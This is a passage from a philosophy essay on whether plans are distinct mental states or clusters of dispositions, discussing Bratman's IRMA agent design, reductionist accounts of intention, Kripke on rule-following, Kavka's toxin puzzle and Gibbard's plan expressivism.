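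A reductionist can answer that at breakfast she acquired a new desire to take 101. Tolvanen (2019), in *Intentions in tension*, suggests this reply and adds that forming the desire is no more mysterious than forming an intention would be. But an intention affects whether she weighs the roads against each other at all, while a desire affects the result when she does. If a passenger remarks that 280 is two minutes faster today, a driver with a strong enough desire for 101 will weigh the two minutes against it and stay on 101. A driver who has merely settled on 101 may let the remark pass without weighing anything. If the passenger insists that she think about it, she will switch at once, because she never cared which road she took.

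### A plan as part of a machine

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman and two AI researchers at the research institute SRI International, David Israel and Martha Pollack, turned this theory into a design for an artificial agent. They saw a gap between two traditions. AI researchers had written programs that searched for a sequence of actions to reach a given goal, usually assuming that the world would not change during the search. Decision theorists had explained how to choose among given alternatives, but not where the alternatives come from or how long choosing takes. A real agent has to find possible actions and choose among them with limited computing power, and the longer it deliberates, the more likely it is that the facts it started from have changed.

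The design has four stores of information and several processes that work on them. One store holds the agent's beliefs and another its desires. The *plan library* holds recipes, which are beliefs about which actions produce which results under which conditions. The last store holds the plans the agent has actually adopted, which consist of intentions.

- The *means-end reasoner* takes a partial plan and proposes ways to fill it in. If the agent intends to read a certain book today, it proposes the library and the bookstore. It can run at any time, but it must run before it is too late to fill in the plan.
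- The *opportunity analyzer* proposes options in response to changes in the world, whether or not they serve anything the agent already intends.
- The *compatibility filter* checks each proposed option against existing plans and blocks those that conflict with them.
- The *filter override mechanism* runs alongside the compatibility filter. It contains a list of conditions under which a conflicting option deserves a hearing anyway.
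- The *deliberation process* weighs the options that get through, and produces new intentions, which go into the store of plans.

The filter only helps if it takes much less effort than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues therefore allow it to be crude, for example by checking only whether two actions overlap in time and place. A "leaky" filter lets through some options that conflict with the agent's plans, and a "clogged" one blocks some that don't, but either could still save more effort than it takes.

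Bratman and colleagues distinguish five things that can happen to a new option. Each row below adds an example involving an agent who plans to attend a meeting at two o'clock.

| New option | Conflicts with the plan? | Triggers an override? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee at four | No | Not needed | She considers it in the normal way |
| Collecting a sick child at two | Yes | Yes | She reconsiders and gives up the meeting |
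| A call from her manager at two | Yes | Yes | She reconsiders and keeps to the meeting |
| A sale that starts at two | Yes | No | She ignores it, and would have rejected it anyway |
| A free concert at two | Yes | No | She ignores it, though she would have gone had she thought about it |

The concert looks like a mistake, but an agent designed never to make this mistake would have to deliberate about nearly every offer, and would lose the benefit of having plans. Deliberation also takes time, so even a change for the better may not be worth the thought it requires.

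In such a machine a plan is an identifiable part. If an engineer found and deleted the entry "attend the meeting at two", the machine would stop looking for a route to the meeting and start considering other uses of the afternoon. This is the clearest example so far of what a difference of state would be. But even in this machine, the entry is a plan because of what the rest of the system does with it, not because of its content. The plan library might contain the same steps for getting to the same meeting, and there they would be only a recipe. They become the agent's plan when they are stored where the filter and the means-end reasoner will use them.

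### When to reconsider

Bratman and colleagues left open which conditions should trigger an override. Engineers adopted their design, now known as IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture), but most later work either did not address this question or replaced it with a slightly different one. Cariani returns to it decades later in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*.

His example is a trip from Washington to New York to see a Broadway musical. The traveler has bought train tickets and booked a hotel when she hears that one of her favorite artists will be playing in Washington. To *reconsider* is to deliberate again about the trip, with the concert as an option. To *revise* is to undo her arrangements if she chooses the concert, by canceling the hotel and selling the tickets. Reconsidering does not commit her to revising, since she may still decide to go to New York.

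If the traveler had to compare the two weekends in full to decide whether to reconsider, she would already be doing the deliberation she was trying to avoid. Cariani therefore proposes that an agent should reconsider when some incompatible prospect is valuable enough along a dimension that the agent can assess with little or no computation. The traveler already knows who her favorite artists are, so she can respond to the name on the poster before she knows whether there are seats left or whether the hotel gives refunds.

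Such a rule will sometimes be wrong. A weekend that is somewhat better than New York in ten ways, but outstanding in none, will never trigger it. Cariani accepts that any override must predict the outcome of deliberation imperfectly, since a perfect one would make deliberation unnecessary. Bratman faced a related problem about people. A firm habit of not reconsidering may be best overall, but sticking to it when one can see that it will do harm looks like rule-worship. In a later article on the stability of intention, Bratman limits how far the habit's general value can justify sticking to it in a particular case for reflective agents like us, but conjectures that the AI project of designing a planner may not need this limit.

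Cariani also concedes that an agent whose computing power is effectively unlimited for its task doesn't need IRMA's filter, since it can deliberate from scratch every time. On this account, having plans is a way of coping with too little time to think, rather than part of being rational as such.

### The reductionists' reply

Cariani thinks it matters little for AI whether intentions can be reduced to beliefs and desires, because intentions and "mere" desires would play different roles in the machine either way. The question matters much more to philosophers who hope to do without a third kind of mental state.

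Michael Ridge answered Bratman in *Humean Intentions* (1998). Tolvanen sets out his definition, on which someone intends to do something if and only if:

1. she desires to do it,
2. she does not believe that it is beyond her control,
3. no competing desire that she thinks she could act on is as strong, and
4. she desires not to deliberate about it any more unless new, relevant information comes to light.

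Ridge includes the last condition to answer Bratman's worry that someone can want the library most and still be considering the concert. But the third condition rules out ties. The driver desires 280 as much as 101, so on Ridge's definition she cannot intend to take 101 until she desires it more. The definition therefore requires a new desire again, and the passenger's test applies again.

The fourth condition has difficulties too. For Ridge, a desire is either a disposition to take the necessary means to what is desired or a disposition to feel pleasure on learning that it has come about. Tolvanen points out that someone could therefore satisfy the condition just by being disposed to feel pleased at having stopped deliberating, while continuing to deliberate. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, objects on behalf of reductionists who think that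 desires direct our attention. A desire not to deliberate would make the driver watch her own mind for signs of deliberating, as people do when they scold themselves for second-guessing, but we usually stop deliberating without doing this. And someone with a free afternoon may not mind deliberating more but still intend to go to the library.

Sinhababu's own definition has no such desire. For him, it is enough for intending an outcome that a person:

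1. desires the outcome,
2. believes that a certain situation will arise and that acting in a certain way then would make the outcome more likely, and
3. is such that, if she came to believe that the situation had arisen, the desire and the belief would make her start to act in that way without further practical reasoning.

The definition easily accounts for some of the roles Bratman gives intentions. Desires move us to act and make us think about the causes and effects of what we want, so someone who wants to go to Tanner will naturally think about buses.

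Sinhababu's account gives the right answer about when the driver is settled on 101. Before breakfast she would have had to think again on reaching the junction, and afterwards she would not, so she satisfies condition 3 only afterwards. But her desire to reach San Francisco and her belief that 101 leads there are the same at both times. Something else has made condition 3 true, and Bratman can say that this is exactly what he means by an intention. Tolvanen raises a similar suspicion, that the condition leaves part of intending unexplained. If Sinhababu explains that part as a stronger desire for 101, he again has to explain why she drops that desire so readily when the passenger makes her think.

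Sinhababu thinks that non-reconsideration hardly needs explaining. He points out that we don't constantly reconsider our beliefs either, so we should ask why people reopen a question. This is a good reply. He adds that some intentions are more stable than others because the desires they contain are more stable. A man at a pie-eating contest intends to eat three pies, but as the first one fills him up, his desire and his intention fade together. Susie intends to leave Robert, who steals her money. She knows exactly how he will plead and how blue his eyes are, but she changes her mind when she sees them, though she has learned nothing new. Bratman can accept her case, because he says only that she is *disposed* not to reconsider, and a disposition can give way under pressure. The driver is a harder case for Sinhababu, because her desire to reach San Francisco is stable and favors neither road.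 He has to rely on the general tendency of attitudes to persist, so he needs to explain which attitude persisted.

According to Sinhababu, people's beliefs about what they will do exclude some options. Someone who believes he will not be Pope at noon can't intend to issue a papal bull then, and someone who believes he will be at Tanner at noon can't seriously plan to be elsewhere. This explanation works when people expect to succeed, but Sinhababu also lets people intend what they expect to fail at, such as a last-second basketball shot from beyond halfcourt. In the case of the two linked video games, the player wants to hit each target, believes that his movements make each hit more likely, and acts accordingly. By Sinhababu's conditions, he intends to hit both. He doesn't expect to hit either, so no conflicting beliefs exclude one of the intentions. Sinhababu must therefore say that it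 can be perfectly rational to have intentions that one knows cannot all succeed. Many people would accept that, but it abandons the norm that Bratman used to tell plans from mere aims.

Sinhababu offers his account only as a description of how humans form intentions. He "happily" concedes that engineers who followed Bratman could build machines whose intentions do not consist of beliefs and desires. If his account is correct, an IRMA agent would have plans as a kind of state separate from beliefs and desires, but humans would not.

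### Roles as clusters of dispositions

Even if intending does not reduce to a combination of desiring and believing, a plan could still be only a pattern of dispositions.

Sinhababu's summary of Bratman's theory already lists dispositions to do the intended action, to leave the question closed and to think about the means. A disposition to exclude options is easy to add. If an intention is whatever plays this role, and having these dispositions is enough to play it, then anyone who has them has the intention. On this objection, a functional role is just a cluster of dispositions.

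Bratman argued in 1984 that intentions are "distinctive states of mind", but he was distinguishing them from desires and beliefs. Dispositionalists such as Schwitzgebel think that desires and beliefs are patterns of dispositions too, so an intention can be distinct from both and still be another such pattern. Tolvanen similarly says that both sides of the debate over reduction can agree that an intention is a collection of dispositions, and that they disagree about which mental states underlie it. Bratman's list of roles is therefore not enough on its own to establish a difference of state.

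The difference in pattern survives and is clearer than it was before Bratman. Ryle said that resolutions and addictions are very different kinds of tendency but did not explain the difference. We can now say that a resolution involves dispositions to drop conflicting options and to treat the question of what to do as closed, while an addict need not be disposed to do either about the next cigarette. Whether an agent has these dispositions does not depend on anyone's purposes in describing it. An IRMA agent discards an incompatible option before weighing it, and an engineer could confirm this by checking how little computing time it spent on the option. There will be borderline cases, since a filter can let some incompatible options through, and it may be partly up to us how often this can happen before we stop speaking of a plan.

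If the dispositions that make up a plan include dispositions to reason through such steps, the table courier lacks some of them, because he has no process for proposing means or ruling out options.

A defender of a difference of state can ask what unifies the cluster. Two machines, for example, might each be due at a meeting at two. The first stores the meeting in a single entry that all its processes read. In the second, a programmer has written separate routines to look up a bus, turn down other offers and prevent reconsideration, each with its own copy of the time. Until the meeting is cancelled, the machines behave alike. Someone then cancels it by deleting the first machine's entry and the copy in the second machine's bus routine. The first machine is now free at two, while the second stops looking for a bus but still turns down other offers for that time. It seems natural to say that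 only the first machine had a single plan, and that the second had a collection of habits that resembled one.

A dispositionalist can say that a planner's dispositions come and go together, and count this as part of the pattern. He can even agree that a single inner state makes them do so, and still identify the plan with the pattern rather than the state. Bratman's theory is compatible with either view.

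### Planning as simulation

A more recent objection is that planning does take inner machinery, but not the kind Bratman described. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an anonymized abstract for a 2026 conference, draws on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the outcomes of its choices. In *model-based* reinforcement learning, the agent also learns how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. It can then try out a series of actions in this model before taking any of them. The abstract identifies planning with this use of a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions.

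Its evidence comes from tasks in which one choice affects which choices come next. Suppose a player picks one of two doors. The left door leads to a red room 70 percent of the time and to a blue room otherwise, and the right door has these odds reversed. A bet in the red room pays off 60 percent of the time, and one in the blue room 30 percent. The left door is then worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.51, and the right door 0.39. One day the player goes through the left door, ends up in the blue room, and discovers that bets there now pay off 80 percent of the time. A player who repeats whatever was last rewarded will choose the left door again. A player with a model of the task works out that the left door is now worth 0.66 and the right door 0.74, and switches to the right door even though she was just rewarded for choosing the left. The abstract treats this kind of sensitivity as a sign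 of planning and cites studies in which people's choices show it.

The idea that planning is simulation threatens two claims that the abstract attributes to Bratman. The first is that forming an intention ends deliberation and comes before planning. If planning is simulation, it is a form of deliberation, so an intention can at best arise at the same time as planning. The second is that forming an intention switches our thinking from ends to means. But a simulation computes the value of an end by running through the ways of reaching it, so the agent selects means and ends together. The abstract extends this from choices such as whether to get a drink down to the angle of the arm that reaches for it.

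Part of this dispute is about the word "planning", which can mean working out what to do or having settled it. Simulation is a theory of how agents work out what to do. Bratman and colleagues did not specify how their deliberation process works, and Cariani assumes, for the sake of argument, that it calculates expected value. The process could also use a simulator, which would run before the agent forms an intention and again when she works out how to carry it out. The 1988 design does not require all planning to come after intending.

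A defender of Bratman can also ask how the simulator copes with limited time. If an agent looks ten choices ahead, with five options at each, there are 5<sup>10</sup>, or nearly ten million, possible sequences. She can't simulate them all at every moment, so something has to determine which she simulates and when she stops. Existing plans are well suited to doing both. The door game cannot show whether people use plans this way, because each round ends after two choices and the player has nothing to stay committed to.

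The objection is stronger against the view that people always choose ends before means. People often choose an end because the means are easy, as when a family picks the museum because the tram stops outside. Bratman should grant this, but he can still say that settling on the museum changes the family's thinking, so that they look up tram times and stop comparing the museum with the zoo.

That claim can be tested. An experimenter could have people choose a goal that takes a dozen steps to reach, then make a rival goal slightly better halfway through. Someone who simulates afresh at each step should switch as soon as the rival is better. Someone with a plan in Bratman's sense should carry on until the difference is large enough to make her reconsider, and should switch at a much smaller difference if the experimenter asks her to think it over.

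## Whether plans and dispositions answer to different standards, 1982 to 2025

Bratman's norms of consistency and means-end coherence apply to intentions but not to desires. If no such norms apply to dispositions either, plans differ from dispositions in a principled way, whatever plans are made of.

Suppose that one Friday the bread courier, lost in thought, turns left before the bridge and ends up in the park. He has failed to do what he settled on doing, and when he notices, he will say that he went wrong. If the habit courier ends up in the park, his habit has lapsed for a day, but he has made no mistake, because a habit doesn't set a standard that he could fail to meet. If the bread courier instead decides at the corner that he would rather sit in the park, he has dropped his plan but hasn't violated it, because an agent violates a plan only by acting against it while he still has it.

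### Kripke on going wrong

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book mainly about meaning, Saul Kripke gave the best-known argument that plans and dispositions answer to different standards. He imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57 and now gives 125 as the sum of 68 and 57. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quaddition*, which matches addition for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Her past answers fit both functions, so the skeptic asks what fact about her makes 125 the right answer, if she means to use the word as she did before.

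One candidate for what makes a person mean addition by "plus" is her disposition to give the sum. Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes. A clerk who tends to forget to carry may answer 115 when asked for 68 + 57. If her dispositions determine what she means, then by "plus" she means a function that yields 115 here, and her answer is correct. On this theory she could hardly ever be wrong. Kripke thinks that she has failed to follow her own intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) quotes his conclusion that "the relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive".

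Someone who intends to see a play on Wednesday but stays at home to grade exams has uncontroversially not done what he intended. Whether his intention also obliged him to go is much more controversial. After all, a wrong weather forecast also fails to match what happens, but the weather was not obliged to match it. Ginsborg (2020), in *Going on as one ought*, offers a reading of Kripke that falls between these claims. On this reading, what a speaker means by a word entitles her to say that she is going on as she ought from her earlier uses of it, but not that what she says is true. This fits plans well, since a plan sets out how an agent is to go on from a decision he has already made, even if it was a bad one.

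Dispositionalists usually reply that only some dispositions count. The philosopher Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that Jones means addition if she is stably disposed to answer with the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. Normal situations are those in which she is clearheaded, rather than drunk, exhausted or breathing mind-altering chemicals. Her disposition is stable if the ratio of wrong answers to right ones tends towards zero as she faces more questions. On this view, the clerk's answer of 115 is a mistake if she gives it only when she is tired.

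The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Jones might mean some other function and be consistently wrong, even when she is clearheaded. There are infinitely many such functions, and it's hard to see how to exclude them all except by adding that Jones means addition, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Warren can reply that this is impossible, because on his view meaning addition *consists* in answering as Jones does when clearheaded. But he then has to explain why clearheaded answers count and drunken ones don't. The natural explanation is that clearheaded people are better at doing what they mean to do, which uses the notion he set out to define.

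Another version of the reply appeals to correction. The bread courier would turn back from the park as soon as he noticed where he was, so the detour counts as an error by his own dispositions. This seems right for most slips. But people also "correct" things they were doing properly. If a stranger persuades the courier that it is Thursday, he will turn round on the bridge and go home. To exclude this correction, we have to know what he was trying to do.

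The philosopher David Lewis suggested an answer closer to Dennett's. Someone who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get big, while someone who quadds starts doing something different, so addition is the better interpretation of what a person intends. Similarly, the best interpretation of the clerk is that she adds and sometimes forgets to carry, and of the bread courier that he plans to fetch bread and was daydreaming. The courier knows where he is going without working out the simplest theory of his own walks, as a critic will point out, but an interpreter must also account for his ready answer to "where are you off to?"

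A dispositional theory can distinguish carrying out a plan from slipping up if it is allowed to mention what the agent believes, wants and is trying to do. Kripke's argument is a serious problem for theories meant to define plans without mentioning any other attitude, but Schwitzgebel's theory is not one of them.

### A million dollars for an intention

Plans also seem to differ from dispositions in the reasons for which people can have them. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Gregory Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who shows someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if a reliable brain scanner shows that, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money.

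Suppose that she would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness. By tomorrow afternoon, her possible gains and losses are as follows:

| | She leaves the toxin | She drinks it |
|---|---|---|
| The money has arrived | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| The money has not arrived | $0 | −$10,000 |

In both rows she does $10,000 better by not drinking the toxin, and she can work this out tonight, so she expects not to drink it. She therefore doesn't intend to drink it, and the scanner will find no intention. She would gladly be ill for a day to become a millionaire, but the money depends on her intending to drink, not on her drinking.

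She could give herself a reason to drink, for example by hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't, but the contract forbids such arrangements. Kavka explains her difficulty by distinguishing reasons for *intending* from reasons for *acting*. She has strong reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. An intention depends on the reasons the agent sees for the act, much as a belief depends on evidence, so she cannot form an intention just because having it would pay.

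A pill that made her lift the vial to her lips at three o'clock would avoid the difficulty. The million dollars would be an excellent reason to take it, and she would then be disposed to drink however pointless she thought it. (It is less clear that the scanner would find an intention. The contract rules out hiring a hypnotist to implant one, so Kavka seems to have thought that such a trick might work.)

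Dispositions, like intentions, can be hard to acquire for a reward. If the billionaire offered a million dollars for being disposed by midnight to sneeze at roses, she couldn't acquire that disposition just by deciding to. But she would only lack the means, which a pharmacist might be able to supply. In the toxin case, she has the usual means of forming an intention, which is to think about what to do, but the more carefully she thinks, the clearer it becomes that she will not drink the toxin.

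The puzzle also does not show that intentions aren't dispositions. Kavka himself calls them "dispositions to act which are based on reasons to act". On his account, the pill would give her a disposition that is not based on reasons to act.

David Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, thinks that a rational person can win the money because it would be rational for her to drink. He begins with two farmers who would each do better if they harvested together. The first farmer's crops will be ready next week and the second's in two weeks. The first is about to retire to Florida, so he will have nothing to gain by returning his neighbor's help. The neighbor, who is a good judge of sincerity, foresees this and doesn't help. If the first farmer always chooses the act with the best consequences from then on, he will harvest alone.

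Gauthier concludes that we should judge a way of deliberating by how well a person's life goes if she uses it, counting the acts it makes possible as well as the acts it recommends. She may commit herself if she expects to do better by making and keeping the commitment than by making none. Afterwards, she should consider only acts compatible with it. In the toxin puzzle, making and keeping the commitment leaves her with $990,000 and making none leaves her with nothing, so she should form the intention and then drink. If she dreaded the illness as much as losing two million dollars, she could not rationally commit herself.

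He answers the objection that drinking will do her no good when the time comes by imagining another offer. Suppose the billionaire would accept, as proof of her intention, that she spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube in her mouth and a time lock on the vial. Most people would put up with that for a million dollars. He asks why one wouldn't simply decide to drink and avoid the bad night. He thinks it mad not to be the sort of person who would drink.

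Being that sort of person is a disposition, and hardly anyone would deny that it is worth having here. The dispute is whether its value makes the act of drinking rational. Gauthier rejects the comparison with belief. Truth is a standard for each belief, whatever good the belief may do, but he sees no reason to think that single acts have a comparable standard. This is his main disagreement with Kavka, and I think Kavka has the better argument. If asked why she is drinking poison, a woman who already has the money can only cite an intention that has served its purpose. Bratman also disagrees with Gauthier, and *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele 1996) criticizes both Gauthier's solution and the lessons Kavka drew. Rudy-Hiller (2019) reports in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* that philosophers still disagree about exactly which constraint on intention the puzzle reveals.

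### A bad plan and a good disposition

The philosopher Sophie Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, finds a similar split in the theory of rational belief. Her subject is *conditionalization*, a rule for changing one's credences, or degrees of confidence, which run from 0 to 1. On learning some evidence *E*, a person should become as confident of a hypothesis *H* as she previously was of *H* given *E*:

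Pr<sub>E</sub>(H) = Pr(H | E)

Suppose Horowitz is choosing a pet for her son from a green lizard, a red salamander and a spotted salamander, and a friend has no idea which she prefers. If the friend learns that the pet is a salamander, then under conditionalization she should be 50 percent confident that it is red.

Philosophers often say that someone who is ready to respond in this way has a plan to conditionalize. Horowitz thinks this is a mistake because of how we naturally assess plans. A planner asks, from her own point of view, what will happen if she carries out the plan. When the plan is about what to believe, she wants the resulting beliefs to be accurate. But the friend doesn't carry out this plan just because the pet is a salamander. She also has to learn that it is one and adopt the credence the plan prescribes. She should therefore ask how accurate that credence will be *given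 that she has adopted it*.

Usually this makes no difference. But suppose Horowitz likes her friend to be right and is uncannily good at matching her choices to the friend's beliefs. If the friend believes the pet is red, Horowitz will buy the red salamander. If the friend believes it is spotted, Horowitz will buy the spotted one. If the friend is neutral, Horowitz will toss a coin.

We can measure inaccuracy by squared error. This is the square of the gap between the friend's credence that the pet is red and the truth value, which is 1 if the pet is red and 0 if it is spotted. A credence of 0.5 always has an error of 0.5<sup>2</sup>, or 0.25. A credence of 1 has an error of 0 if the pet is red and 1 if it is spotted. The next table compares two ways of calculating the average.

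| Credence in "red" | Error if the colors stay equally likely whatever she believes | Error given that she adopts the credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Conditionalization does best in the middle column. In the last column, being certain of red and being certain of spotted do equally well and best, because either belief makes itself true. If Horowitz is right about plans, a planner should use the last column, so conditionalization is a bad plan. Yet it still seems irrational to be certain of red when nothing the friend has learned favors red over spotted.

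The friend is in a position much like that of Kavka's millionaire. If she were certain of red, she would be right, but that gives her no evidence about the pet before she becomes certain. The cases differ afterwards, because intending to drink the toxin doesn't make drinking it worthwhile, whereas a friend who knows she is certain of red has excellent evidence for red. Someone could reasonably think that her certainty is then rational and that only the way she arrived at it was odd.

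Horowitz argues that conditionalization is nevertheless a good disposition, because we naturally assess dispositions from the outside, as theorists, and can choose a standard that suits our theory. She compares three people who are sure that a particular pet is green if it is a lizard. On learning that it is a lizard, Connie becomes confident that it is green, as conditionalization requires. Donnie becomes confident that it is blue, which looks inaccurate from his own perspective. Super-Connie takes into account everything a theorist would know about her situation, including that she has learned the evidence, that she will adopt a certain credence and that this credence is the rational one. Super-Connie will be more accurate than Connie, but Horowitz does not think she is more rational, because we expect people to respond only to what they have learned.

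This is a sensible account of rational belief, but it distinguishes plans from dispositions less well. Suppose the friend can take one of two pills before the pet is chosen. One would dispose her to conditionalize, and the other would dispose her to become certain of red on hearing "salamander". If she cares only about accuracy, she should use the last column of the table and take the second pill, even though she is choosing between dispositions. An outsider can also assess a plan as a response to what the planner knew. So which standard applies seems to depend on whether someone is choosing a state in advance or evaluating a response to evidence, not on whether the state is a plan.

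### Plans to make and plans to follow

In *Bridging Rationality and Accuracy*, Miriam Schoenfield (2015) had already argued that a single plan can be judged by two standards, as a plan to follow and as a plan to make. She asks how a perfectly rational agent who knows nothing yet about the world would program a robot to form beliefs. The robot will do exactly what its program prescribes, so the agent should choose the plan that is best to *follow*. People are less reliable at carrying out their plans. Flying to the moon might be the best vacation plan to follow, but it is a terrible plan to *make*, because anyone who made it would spend the week filing requests with NASA.

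Schoenfield's main example is a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Ground control warns her that the thin air at her altitude impairs reasoning, and that pilots there judge their range correctly only half the time. If her instruments and maps settle the question when read properly, following the plan "believe what the instruments and maps support" would give her a squared error of 0. But if she makes that plan, she will probably trust her own calculation and be certain of the wrong answer half the time, for an average error of 0.5. If she plans to suspend judgment at a credence of 0.5, her error will be 0.25. So the first plan is better to follow but worse to make. Schoenfield suggests that "rational" may be ambiguous between these two standards.

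She also suggests that we can make plans that we would prefer not to carry out. For example, someone who always leaves half an hour late and wants to leave at 10:30 will plan to leave at 10. Kavka's puzzle raises a doubt about whether this familiar trick involves a real plan. If the man knows that he has no reason to leave before 10:30, it is unclear what would make him leave at 10. And if he never intended to leave then, he has set himself a reminder rather than made a plan.

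Topey, in *Best Laid Plans*, argues that the same rules are best by both standards once we hold fixed which rules the agent can follow. A pilot who can't count on reading her evidence correctly shouldn't treat doing so as one of her options. Suspending judgment is also the best plan to follow among those she can expect to carry out. The robot gets different advice because it has more options. If Topey is right, the two standards reflect different assumptions about an agent's abilities, whereas if Schoenfield is right, the same plan can be good by one standard and bad by the other. Neither view gives plans a standard that doesn't also apply to dispositions.

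### From standards to roles

The general objection is that different standards of assessment need not imply different states. A restaurant critic and a health inspector, for example, judge the same soup by different standards. Horowitz claims only that certain ways of assessing plans and dispositions are the most natural, and she allows that we can assess plans in other ways. On this evidence alone, the distinction could just be a difference in how we describe the same state.

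Kavka's puzzle suggests a good reply. On Thursday evening, someone tells the bread courier and the habit courier that the bakery has shut for good and that nothing else is worth crossing the bridge for. Both believe her. She then offers each man $1,000 if, at midnight, he is still in the state that has been taking him across the bridge every Friday. The habit courier gets the money because his habit never depended on having a reason to cross. The bread courier can't get it, because his plan ended when he heard the news and the $1,000 is no reason to cross. The critic and the inspector don't change the soup by tasting it, but here the reasons for and against crossing affect whether the state survives, and states that respond to different reasons have different functional roles.

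Like Bratman's roles, this shows a difference in pattern but not in state, because a dispositionalist can add to his list that a plan tends to disappear when the agent sees no point in the act. The table courier would also lose his $1,000, because his table has an entry for the news about the bakery that makes him stop heading for the bridge. Someone who denies that he ever had a plan must say that his state only varied with the reasons for crossing and was never *based* on them. Kavka left others to explain exactly how intentions relate to the reasons they are based on, a task he thought difficult and worthwhile.

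## Gibbard's account of normative judgments as plans, 1990 to 2022

Allan Gibbard's theory began with norms, not plans. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he argued that someone who calls an act rational is expressing her acceptance of norms that permit it, not stating a fact about it. This account requires a distinction between accepting a norm and merely tending to behave as it prescribes. Gibbard described someone with only the tendency as *in the grip of* the norm. Acceptance requires language, so only humans are capable of it, but a dog can also be in the grip of a norm. Jonathan Birch, in an abstract for *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* (2016), suggests that there are several grades of being in a norm's grip, from bare urges to much more sophisticated ways of guiding action.

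Gibbard illustrated the difference with the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. Milgram advertised in the New Haven papers for subjects for what he said was a study of learning and memory. He paid them only $4.00 plus 50 cents for carfare, according to Pigden and Gillet's *Milgram, Method and Morality*. An experimenter told each subject to give a "learner" in another room increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but the subject didn't know. At 150 volts the learner shouted that his heart was bothering him and that he refused to go on. According to Scientific American, subjects were most likely to protest or quit at this point, but in the best-known version of the experiment most continued to the end.

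On Gibbard's reading, a man who continued may have accepted norms that, on balance, required him to stop. He kept pressing the switches because he was in the grip of norms of politeness and of doing one's job. Anyone who inferred his judgment from his actions would get it wrong.

Other readings of the experiments fit this less well. Künstler (2024), in *Understanding the Actions of Milgram's Subjects*, describes a "normative approach" on which the subjects were following explicit rules that they already considered justified. If so, some of them accepted the norm of finishing the experiment, and their judgment and behavior agreed. To tell whether a subject was acting against his own judgment, we need evidence of which norms he accepted besides his use of the shock switches.

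Gibbard offered two signs that someone accepts a norm. She tends to *avow* it when she speaks freely and other people hold her to consistency. It also tends to *govern* her, meaning that the conclusions she reached in discussing absent situations influence what she does, thinks and feels when she faces a similar one. If she and her friends conclude that they ought to give to famine relief, and this moves her to give when the next famine comes, a norm governs her. Someone can smoke out of habit without a norm governing her, because her motive didn't come from discussion. Sinnott-Armstrong (1993), in *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism*, quotes Gibbard's definition of acceptance as "whatever psychic state, if any," gives rise to both avowal and governance.

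This sounds like a difference of state, since Gibbard identifies acceptance with what produces the dispositions, not the dispositions themselves. But he describes the state only by its effects, and with "if any" he leaves open whether a single state produces them all. The philosopher Simon Blackburn, in an abstract for *Meaning, Decision, and Norms* (2022), a volume on Gibbard's work, doubts that we need a special kind of normative governance. He thinks the self-consciousness of social creatures can explain why we worry whether our feelings are justified.

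Sinnott-Armstrong objects that a person can avow a norm without being governed by it. He imagines concluding that he is morally required to report his betting income to the tax authorities. He is sure that he won't be caught and won't feel guilty, and he has no motivation to report it. If acceptance requires governance, he has not accepted the norm, though he seems to believe it. If avowal is enough, acceptance could be an ordinary belief, and the account would no longer be distinctively expressivist. Gibbard could reply that a tendency to follow a norm may be present but overridden, as in a Milgram subject who protests but carries on. That reply doesn't help with the tax evader, who has no such tendency. One may doubt that he means what he says about tax, but it is hard to justify that doubt without assuming Gibbard's theory.

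### Plans for every contingency

In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard replaced the acceptance of norms with planning in his account. A plan in his sense is an attitude that determines what to do in various contingencies, expected or hypothetical. To conclude that crossing the bridge is now the thing to do is to decide to cross it. Daskal (2009) points out in *Plan-Based Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes* that Gibbard stipulates that the phrase "the thing to do" works this way. Gibbard's substantive claim is that the ordinary word "ought" works the same way.

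Judgments about other people require an unusual kind of plan. Suppose Steve has a dry throat, and Jeremy thinks he ought to take a drink while Alice thinks he ought not. If Jeremy were planning for having a dry throat himself, and Alice for having one herself, they could both carry out their plans and would not disagree. So Gibbard counts the agent's identity as part of the situation. Jeremy plans to drink if he is Steve, in exactly Steve's circumstances, and Alice plans not to drink if she is Steve in those circumstances. No one could carry out both plans, so they *disagree in plan*.

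Gibbard also has to explain why arguments about what one ought to do can be valid. Sinnott-Armstrong gives this example: it is wrong to kill; if it is wrong to kill, it is wrong to pay someone to kill; therefore it is wrong to pay someone to kill. A person can accept the second premise without opposing killing, so "wrong" can't express opposition every time it occurs. Yet if its meaning changes between the sentences, the argument is invalid. This is the Frege-Geach problem. Gibbard solves it by identifying each judgment with what it rules out, a method he had used for norms in 1990.

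Suppose the bakery is either open or shut, and a person can either cross the bridge or stay at home. The table shows which act each of four plans prescribes for her now, depending on what she believes about the bakery.

| Her plan | She believes the bakery is open | She believes the bakery is shut |
|---|---|---|
| Cross either way | Cross | Cross |
| Cross only if it is open | Cross | Stay |
| Cross only if it is shut | Stay | Cross |
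| Stay either way | Stay | Stay |

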